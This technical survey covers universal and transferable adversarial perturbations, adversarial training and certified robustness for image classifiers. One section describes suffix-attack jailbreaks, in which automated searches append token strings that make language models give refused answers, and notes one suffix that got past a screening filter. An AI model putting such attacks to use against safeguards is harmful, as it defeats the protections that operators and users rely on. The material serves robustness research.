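# Whether adversarial training and model scale remove universal and transferable vulnerabilities

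## Universal attacks, transferred attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the model is an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed a handful of randomly chosen photographs that the network AlexNet classed as ostriches after a little structured noise was added to each. The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and notes that a second group independently developed much the same method as Szegedy's in 2013.

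Most attacks are made for one image and one network. Universal and transferable attacks are more worrying, because a single alteration may spoil thousands of different inputs, and an attack built on a model that anyone can download may also work on a commercial one. Developers have two main defenses: adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks, and making the model larger. Researchers still dispute whether either defense removes these attacks, makes them harder to carry out, or moves the weakness somewhere the training did not cover, and they disagree partly over what counts as removal.

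### Across models, across inputs, across kinds of alteration

Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network also fooled others some of the time, and that how often depended heavily on the size of the alteration. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two small networks of different shapes on one half, and a third network with the same shape as the first on the other half. Then they altered test digits just enough for the first network to get every one wrong, and tested the other two networks on them. The differently shaped network got 26.2% wrong. The network trained on the other half of the data got 5.9% wrong, against about 2.4% when the digits were altered only by random noise of the same strength. When they enlarged the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run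 from 0 to 1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the larger size still caused under 3%.

An attack is transferable if an attacker can build it on one model and use it successfully on another. The first model is called the surrogate, and the second is called the target.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single fixed pattern that would change a network's answer when added to most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then trims the result to the permitted size. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Patterns built from 10,000 images, which changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0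 to 255, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. This "fooling rate" counts all changed labels, including those of images the network had already misclassified. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of labels on one network.

On one network, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same size changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where its answer changes. The directions that cross a boundary most quickly are similar for very different pictures, and many of them lie in a small subspace. A perturbation in a random direction from that subspace changed 38% of labels. Universal perturbations also transferred between networks. One built on VGG-19 changed more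 than 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, although the lowest rate across all pairings of surrogate and target was about 39%.

Universal perturbations need to be larger than those tailored to a single picture. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that on ImageNet, a tailored attack often needs to change pixels by only 2, whereas published universal perturbations use 10. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and then only has to add it to each new picture.

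A defence also has to handle many kinds of alteration. A network that withstands faint changes to an image's pixels may still fail when the image is cropped or blurred. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using optimisation.

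### Threat models and budgets

No model can withstand an attacker with no limits, so claims about robustness need a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. For the makers of a malware detector, for instance, malware classified as harmless matters far more than harmless software classified as malware.

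An attacker's capability is usually defined by a budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For images, this change is commonly measured with the ℓ∞ norm, the greatest change to any single pixel, and a typical budget is 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the overall size of the change, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to all of them. Using a budget assumes that changes within it don't alter the image's true class, which is false for large budgets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

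The assumption is doubtful even at 8. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran a small human study of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They estimated that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. A network counted as wrong on such an image may therefore agree with a human viewer.

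Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but still defend their use. Robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks, but a model that isn't robust to small changes almost certainly won't be robust to realistic attacks either. They add that an attack that exceeds the stated budget may be informative but does not break the defence.

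The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the target repeatedly or build the attack on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. A defence that survives white-box tests should survive black-box attacks too, but the reverse does not hold, so white-box tests are useful even though they can seem unrealistically harsh. Some defences only make the gradients unreliable, so attacks that follow the gradients fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who estimates the gradients from queries can still find those examples.

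### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs two ideas from ordinary training. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for a given input and correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss or lower it. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and bring the loss down. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up:

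$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S}\left[\,\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\right)\right]$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and δ the alteration so far. S is the set of alterations within the budget, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any alteration outside S back to the edge of S.

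The attack starts from a random δ inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient at the current altered image, keeps only the sign for each pixel, moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. With that budget, a pixel with brightness 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and brightening keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

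An attacker makes a universal perturbation the same way, but keeps one δ for all images and follows the gradient of the average loss over many of them.

PGD's search can miss the most damaging perturbation within its budget. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack, is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attack within the same budget.

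### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train the network to answer correctly when attacked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple version in which they computed ten universal perturbations for one network, added them to about half the training images and trained for five more passes through the data. A newly computed perturbation then changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure on the improved network raised this to 80.0%, and further rounds did not help either. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that networks in such schemes overfit to the fixed set of perturbations.

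Adversarial training in its now usual form makes the attacks afresh as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted alteration that most increases the loss for a given image and set of weights. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep the average loss over the data D low even after these alterations. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch. Standard training uses only unaltered inputs.

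If a model solves the objective perfectly, so that the loss is small for every alteration in S, then no attack within S works, including attacks that nobody has invented. But PGD can't guarantee this, because the bad alterations it finds are not provably the worst. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient-following attacks but not a proof, and they allowed that isolated worse points might exist.

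Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Under white-box PGD with a budget of 8, its accuracy was 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. Against seven-step attacks built on an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had undergone only standard training, accuracy was 86.0%, almost as high as on unaltered images. A report that a robust model resists transferred attacks therefore means little unless one knows which surrogate model was used to build them. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% white-box accuracy under a stronger set of attacks, while the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%.

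In early work on adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack, and attacks transferred to them less well. These results raised the hope that adversarial training and scale together might remove universal and transferable vulnerabilities.

The objective above concerns attacks tailored to each image. For universal attacks, the maximum is taken outside the average, because a single δ is applied to every image. An attacker who tailors perturbations could always choose that same δ, so within the same perturbation budget the worst universal attack can do no more damage than the worst tailored ones. Universal perturbations should therefore be easier to defend against, but according to Shafahi and colleagues, universal attacks on ImageNet typically use a larger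 budget than ordinary adversarial training can handle on that dataset.

### Suffix attacks on language models

Language models are vulnerable to similar attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. One way to produce a jailbreak is a suffix attack, in which an automated search finds a string of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads) to add to the end of a request. The same technique can make a language model that filters email classify spam as genuine. Text has no natural counterpart to a pixel budget, so experimenters usually cap the length of the string and the amount of searching. They report the attack success rate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) computes this rate only over inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors don't count as successful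 attacks. Some suffixes are both universal and transferable, meaning that they work on many requests and on several models.

### What it would mean to remove a vulnerability

In the strictest sense, a defender has removed a vulnerability when no attack of that kind exists within the threat model. Mądry and colleagues sought this guarantee. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender must show that no attack works. Tests can refute that claim but cannot establish it, since one failed attack doesn't rule out others. The record of published defences is discouraging, and NIST cites one team that got around 13 of them. Mathematical certificates are available in some cases. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes the network's most likely answer under random noise and, for some inputs, can prove that no small ℓ2 alteration changes it. Formal verification covers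 more exact claims but scales poorly to large networks.

A weaker sense is that attacks still exist but take more work to find. Howe and colleagues measure robustness this way when they plot the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing the defender has used for adversarial training. This is often good enough for ordinary security, where nobody expects perfect protection, but it protects least well against universal and transferable attacks. Whoever finds such an attack can reuse it on every input and on every model that shares the weakness, so even a large increase in the work of finding it may add very little per use.

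Adversarial training may also leave only attacks that people can see. Mummadi and colleagues measured the smallest budget at which they could find a universal perturbation that drove a network's error rate to 75%. A variant of adversarial training aimed at universal perturbations raised that budget from 14.9 to 44.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.4 to 25.6 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but reduced ordinary accuracy by about three and five percentage points respectively. The surviving perturbations were "clearly perceptible". Visibility helps only if a person or a program checks the input. An attacker can put a translucent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to every frame, and an automatic braking system has no human viewer to notice it. In a jailbreak, the person typing the prompt is the attacker, so visibility matters only if software screens for strange text. One of the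 suffix attacks that Howe and colleagues ran got past the filter they had built to do that.

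## What can be proved about universal and transferred attacks

Mummadi and colleagues compare universal and tailored attacks using three risks, each an average loss over the data D for a network with weights θ. The expected risk is the average loss on unaltered inputs. The universal risk is the average loss when the single worst perturbation in the permitted set S is applied to every input. The adversarial risk is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in S for each input separately. They take this last notion from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018).

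$$\rho_{exp}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,\,x,\,y)\right]$$

$$\rho_{uni}(\theta,S) = \sup_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

$$\rho_{adv}(\theta,S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \sup_{\delta(x)\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta(x),\,y)\right]$$

The supremum, sup, is the largest value that the loss reaches or approaches over S. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risks are error rates. The last two formulas differ only in whether the attacker chooses the perturbation before or after seeing the input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes this as a change in the order of logical quantifiers, from one perturbation that fools the model on most inputs to a perturbation chosen for each input.

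### The ordering and its proof

For any S that contains the zero perturbation,

$$\rho_{exp}(\theta) \le \rho_{uni}(\theta,S) \le \rho_{adv}(\theta,S).$$

The first inequality holds because the condition on S lets the attacker change nothing, which already yields the expected risk. Without this condition, the universal risk could fall below the expected risk, for example if the attacker had to alter every input and the only available alteration sharpened blurred photographs.

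The second inequality holds because an attacker who tailors the perturbation to each input could always reuse a single δ. For any δ in S, the loss on each input is at most the largest loss that any member of S causes on that input, so the average loss under δ is at most the adversarial risk. This includes the δ with the highest average loss.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's size or training, or on the inputs being images. For example, S could be the set of suffixes of at most twenty tokens, including the empty one, and L could be 1 whenever a language model gives a forbidden answer.

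Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the attacker may use perturbation A, B or C or leave an image alone.

| Perturbation | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right | right | 0% |
| A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| C | right | right | right | wrong | 25% |

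A universal attacker has to pick one row for all four images, so the universal risk is 50%. An attacker who can choose a row for each image uses A on images 1 and 2, B on image 3 and C on image 4, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, prove that there are intermediate values between these two. Suppose the attacker may still choose a perturbation for each image, but each perturbation must fool at least two of the images. That rules out C, so image 4 is safe and the error rate is 75%. In general, they require each perturbation to fool at least k inputs, which gives a bound on the universal risk that tightens as k grows. The bound holds only if k is no larger than the number of inputs that the worst universal perturbation fools, and computing that number is intractable for real networks. Mummadi and colleagues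 base their variant of adversarial training on a similar sequence, obtained by having small groups of images share a perturbation.

Universal risk can be far lower than adversarial risk. With 1,000 images and 1,000 perturbations, each of which fools a different image and no other, the universal risk is 0.1% and the adversarial risk is 100%. Low universal risk is therefore no evidence of low adversarial risk. In networks that label street scenes, Mummadi and colleagues found that training on shared perturbations gave more robustness to universal attacks but less to tailored ones than ordinary adversarial training did. They suggest that a tailored perturbation can erase features of its image, such as the edges of a windowsill, whereas a universal one has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen and can only add patterns.

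### Transferred attacks

The same reasoning covers transfer. Suppose an attacker builds a perturbation for each input on a surrogate g and keeps it within S. Call it δ_g(x). Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_g(x),\,y)\right] \le \rho_{adv}(\theta,S),$$

because a white-box attacker on the target could have chosen exactly the same perturbations. If δ_g is the same for every input, the target's universal risk is also an upper bound. This is a consequence of the definitions and not a finding of Mummadi and colleagues, whose paper is about universal perturbations. It doesn't matter how large the surrogate is or what data it learned from.

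In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use this relation to test other researchers' evaluations. If a transferred attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack under the same budget, the white-box search missed adversarial examples within that budget.

How close a transferred attack comes to the bound depends on how alike the two models are. *TRS* (2021), a paper on building ensembles whose members don't share weaknesses, gives lower and upper limits on the probability that an attack transfers. Under its assumptions, the lower limit for an attack aimed at a particular wrong class has roughly the form

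$$C - k\sqrt{1-s}$$

where s is the smallest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients on any input. The positive constants C and k depend on each model's accuracy and smoothness and on how well the attack works on the surrogate. The more the gradients agree, the more transfer the theorem guarantees.

Gradients at right angles don't by themselves prevent transfer, because two decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together while the gradients point in different directions almost everywhere. The upper limit is low only if both models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, aren't strictly smooth, because their gradients jump when a unit switches on. Because s is a minimum over all inputs, a single unusual input can make the lower limit useless.

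### How far the bound reaches

All three risks are defined over the same set S, so the bound does not cover attacks outside it. A network with an adversarial risk of 10% at a budget of 2 has a universal risk of at most 10% at that budget, but it could fail on almost every image at a budget of 10. The gap between budgets of 2 and 10 is roughly the gap between tailored and universal budgets on ImageNet. Attackers can also go outside S in other ways, like those who cropped and blurred their phishing pages.

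A perturbation can also have a high average loss but cause few errors. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified image can dominate the average. Over 100 images, a perturbation that causes a loss of 300 on one image and none on the rest has an average loss of 3, while one that causes a loss of 2 on sixty images and none on the rest has an average of only 1.2. A search for the highest average loss would select the first, although the second is far more useful to an attacker. Shafahi et al. and Mummadi et al. both cap the loss on each image for this reason.

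The most serious limit in practice is that nobody observes the adversarial risk directly. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the error rate measured with it is only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and the universal risk may be higher than that measured rate. A network that gets 40% of images wrong under PGD might get 60% wrong under a universal perturbation that PGD did not find.

This has happened often enough with tailored attacks to be a worry. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with searches that don't use gradients, and cut their accuracy to near zero. They argue that training or selecting a model on the measured figure may improve that figure without improving the true risk. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had looked reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks. Athalye,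 Carlini and Wagner list some warning signs of a failed search: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, or an attack with an unlimited budget falls short of 100% success.

A certificate gives an upper bound on the true risk. Xu and Singh build on interval bound propagation, which represents each pixel as a range of permitted values and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The computed ranges are wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact robust. Xu and Singh train networks with this kind of calculation and then check them with a separate verifier designed for universal perturbations.

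On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, they compared their method with three forms of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved accuracy under universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial training | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Universal adversarial training by class | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| Xu and Singh's certified training | 63.12% | 39.88% |

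The proved figures underestimate robustness to universal perturbations because the verifier is incomplete and considers only five images at a time. A perturbation that has to fool just five images can do more damage than one that has to work on the whole test set. The first network's zero therefore does not mean that a universal perturbation fools it on every image. Still, almost everything believed about how well these adversarially trained networks resist universal perturbations rests on failed attacks. The certified network has a much better guarantee, but it misclassifies more than a third of unaltered images.

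Better verifiers may narrow the gap, but Wurm's results suggest that exact answers will still require a lot of computation in the worst case. He considers whether some patch, with pixel values from a finite list, sends every permitted input to one chosen class. He has in mind backdoors planted in the training data, but his definition doesn't depend on the patch's origin, so it also covers a universal attack that never fails. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that this problem is one level above ordinary robustness checking in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problem. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no procedure can always solve the problem with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier. The problem may be much easier for particular networks. Wurm leaves open how hard it is to decide whether every input has its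 own successful perturbation.

### Why one perturbation fools many images

The ordering allows a network to have a high adversarial risk and almost no universal risk. Proofs that tailored adversarial examples exist don't rule this out. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews several such proofs for networks with random weights. In fully connected networks of constant depth, an ℓ2 change of about 1/√d of the input's length is enough to create an adversarial example, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 1/√d is about 2%. Later proofs dropped every restriction on the networks' width, so widening a random network doesn't remove its adversarial examples. But these theorems concern untrained networks and one input at a time, and they don't imply that the same perturbation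 works on many inputs.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) analyzes universal perturbations through the shape of the decision boundary. It measures distances so that, for every image, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label has length 1. This perturbation, r(x), meets the boundary at a right angle.

Their first theorem assumes that the decision boundary is flat near each image. If the vectors r(x) for almost all images lie close to a subspace of m dimensions, then some vector of length proportional to √m changes most labels when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. Random noise needs a length proportional to √d, which is far larger if m is small. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, so the theorem explains its weakness quite well. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and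 the bound is too loose to explain the small universal perturbations that researchers find.

The second theorem brings in curvature. Moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends around the image, a sideways step eventually does. The theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, all but a share β of directions have a boundary that curves towards the image with strength at least κ. It also assumes that a quadratic surface describes the boundary well enough over the distance concerned. Then there is a single perturbation δ that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − η − β of images, with

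$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

For m = 100, κ = 0.25 and η = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3, or three times the length of a tailored perturbation.

The proof uses a random direction from the subspace. For any one image, this direction is unlikely to point strongly away from the boundary, so a step of this length crosses it with probability at least 1 − η − β. Averages over directions and images can be taken in either order, unlike a supremum and an average, so a random direction fools at least that share of images on average. At least one direction must do as well as this average.

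Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the assumption on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the most curved shared directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary curved the same way around images they had not used. Random vectors from this subspace changed nearly 85% of labels, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. Their 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of the r(x) did worse, which supports the curved explanation over the flat one.

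The subspace contains many quite different perturbations, which may be why retraining on ten fixed ones helped so little. The subspaces of different networks also overlap. LeNet and a second architecture shared several of their most curved directions, and directions computed on one ImageNet network were mostly curved for another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose that this overlap is why universal perturbations transfer.

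The theorem gives a sufficient condition for universal perturbations, and a network could have them for other reasons. It measures perturbations by ℓ2 length, whereas most tests with pixel budgets use ℓ∞. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that curved boundaries are not in general easier to attack than flat ones. Vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, and in neural networks it is only correlated with curvature. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, and researchers measure the curvature of a smooth approximation instead.

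Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that many of the curved directions correspond to particular classes. Adding enough of one pattern to almost any CIFAR-10 image made a network classify it as a frog, even when the result looked like a deer with faint diamond stripes. Changes along flat directions had almost no effect. They then kept only the components of images along the most curved directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of these directions was enough for the network to classify almost as well as before. Standard attacks, including universal ones, were concentrated in the same directions.

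If networks are vulnerable along the directions they use to classify, a defence that discards those directions should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested such a defence on AlexNet by shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell only from 57.75% to 55.80%, and perturbations built for the original network now changed 33% of labels instead of all of them. But doubling the size of the perturbations raised that rate to 77%, and an attacker who takes the resizing into account can attack the remaining directions as effectively as before.

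This is experimental evidence, not a theorem, and it assumes that the important directions are much the same for all images and that the network responds to each almost independently of the others. More importantly, Jetley and colleagues studied only networks with standard training. Their result may not hold for adversarial training, which can change the features a network learns instead of discarding some of them. Mummadi and colleagues call for the result to be re-examined on defended models. In their ImageNet tests, a universal perturbation made an undefended network give nearly every image the same wrong label, whereas the errors of adversarially trained networks were spread over many classes.

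## Universal perturbations tested on adversarially trained image classifiers

A network retrained on universal perturbations usually withstands those perturbations but remains vulnerable to new ones. Hayes and Danezis (2017) showed this in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, using a VGG-19 network for CIFAR-10 as the target. They attacked it with a generator, a second neural network that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation and learns from the target's gradients. Before any defence, the generator made the target misclassify about two thirds of images. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a generator against the current target, then retrained the target on the generator's output.

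After each retraining, the target correctly classified nearly all images with the latest perturbations. A new generator trained against the retrained target then fooled it again. The success of these new attacks fell by only 25% between the first round and the last, and by then neither the generator nor the target was improving. Hayes and Danezis argue that if retraining were a real defence, the error would have approached zero over many rounds.

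### Training on a stock of old perturbations

These results fit the suspicion of Mummadi and colleagues that such defences overfit to a fixed set of perturbations. The network can learn to ignore those perturbations but stay vulnerable to others that work equally well, which an attacker can then find.

Training on a growing stock of universal perturbations does not help much. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Perolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) uses fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. The defender keeps adding new perturbations to the stock and trains on random draws from all of it. Mummadi and colleagues ran a version of this on CIFAR-10 for 45 passes through the data, adding one perturbation per pass. Ordinary adversarial training, which makes new attacks for every batch, gave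 better combinations of accuracy and robustness and took 189 seconds per pass, compared with 3,840 for the growing stock.

Adversarial training can also fail against attacks that are not universal. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that, for a network that stands in for a human reader of CT scans, repeated retraining on adversarial examples from the previous version did not improve robustness.

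### One perturbation updated throughout training

The obvious remedy is to compute a new universal perturbation for every batch, but each one takes many passes over many images. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation for the whole of training and change it a little at every step. Their objective puts the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

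For each batch, the trainer adds the current δ to every image and takes one ordinary training step on the weights. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, averaged over the batch, and moves each pixel of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It clips δ to the budget and carries it over to the next batch. If ε and the budget are both 8, a pixel of δ at −8 moves to 0 when its gradient is positive, and to 8 if the gradient is positive again on the next batch.

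This takes two gradient computations per batch, which doubles the compute needed for standard training. A faster variant updates the weights and δ simultaneously. One backward pass can supply both gradients, so the defence adds almost no compute, but each update to δ then uses the weights from before their latest update.

To test the trained networks, Shafahi and colleagues built universal perturbations by following the gradient of the average loss, with the loss on each image capped:

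$$\hat{L} = \min\{L,\ \beta\}$$

Capping the loss at β = 9 made the attack more effective against Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The published training procedure uses the ordinary loss, without a cap.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, they obtained these accuracies:

| Training method | Unaltered images | Universal attack | Tailored attack (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
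| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.21% |

The universally trained network was more accurate than the PGD-trained network under universal attack, but it was already more accurate on unaltered images. The attack lowered its accuracy by nearly two percentage points, and the PGD-trained network's by only about one. Compared with PGD training, universal training on this dataset needed about a quarter of the computation but did not make the network any less sensitive to universal perturbations.

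The variant that needs less computation also reached 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images but fell to 86.1% under universal attack. Mummadi and colleagues doubt whether a perturbation updated in small steps can keep up with the network's changing weights. This variant's larger drop in accuracy is consistent with that doubt, although their own comparison included neither variant.

Universal training matters more on ImageNet, where Shafahi and colleagues could not train networks to resist tailored attacks at the usual universal budget of 10. A universal attack cut the accuracy of a standard AlexNet from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal training, AlexNet's accuracy was 49.5% on unaltered images and 42.0% under attack, compared with 48.4% and 28.3% after a less computationally demanding variant. ResNet-101, a much deeper network, had 7.23% accuracy under universal attack after standard training and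 74.43% after universal training. The defence clearly works at this scale against the attacks they tried, but it reduced AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered images by about seven points, and the attack reduced accuracy by another seven and a half.

### Perturbations shared by groups of images

Mummadi and colleagues' method, shared adversarial training, makes new perturbations for every batch and applies each one to a group of images, called a heap. With a batch of 128 images and heaps of 64, it needs only two perturbations. It starts each one at a random point within the allowed perturbation size, averages the gradient over the images in the heap, takes a step, and repeats this four times. It then adds the perturbation to all 64 images and updates the model on a weighted mixture of altered and unaltered images. This takes the same amount of computation as ordinary PGD training. The method also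 caps the loss at −log 0.2, about 1.6, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the probability of the correct class below 20%.

On CIFAR-10, heaps of 64 raised the budget a universal attack needed to cause a 75% error rate from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 at about 90% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well, reaching 38.1 at 89.7% accuracy. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, heaps of 32 raised the budget from 8.4 to about 15 with no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 at 72.7% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training reached 23.9 at 71.8% accuracy.

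Most of the protection therefore comes from generating new attacks, and sharing them adds a modest amount. Individual results are also noisy. In one series of ordinary adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, raising the training budget from 22 to 26 cut the measured robustness from 93.3 to 63.8. Any one pair of runs would therefore be weak evidence, but the advantage of heaps of 64 on CIFAR-10 is believable because it holds across many settings.

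### The trade-off with tailored attacks

Mummadi and colleagues ran their clearest test of the trade-off on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network must label every pixel with a category such as road, building or pedestrian. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one particular street scene, whatever photograph it received. An attack succeeded if at least 95% of the pixel labels matched that scene's. The researchers compared two hardened networks with about equal accuracy on unaltered photographs, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other with heaps of five. The table gives the smallest budgets at which the attacks succeeded.

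| Network | Tailored attack, chosen scene | Universal attack, chosen scene | Universal attack, any errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Compared with training on ordinary perturbations, training on shared ones nearly doubled the budget needed for a universal attack but nearly halved the budget needed for a tailored one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the two networks also trained with different budgets, 30 for the shared perturbations and 8 for the ordinary ones. The universal figures come from only 16 test photographs.

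Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation can add structure, such as patches of vegetation from the chosen scene, but cannot erase structure whose position the attacker doesn't know. An attacker who has the photograph can weaken an edge by darkening its bright side and brightening its dark side, but the same pattern would add an edge to another photograph. A similar limit applies to large heaps, even though the attacker has all the images, because one small pattern can't cancel the edges in 64 images at once. Training on such perturbations therefore exposes a network to plenty of added structure but little erased structure. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at the perturbations, and nobody has tested it directly.

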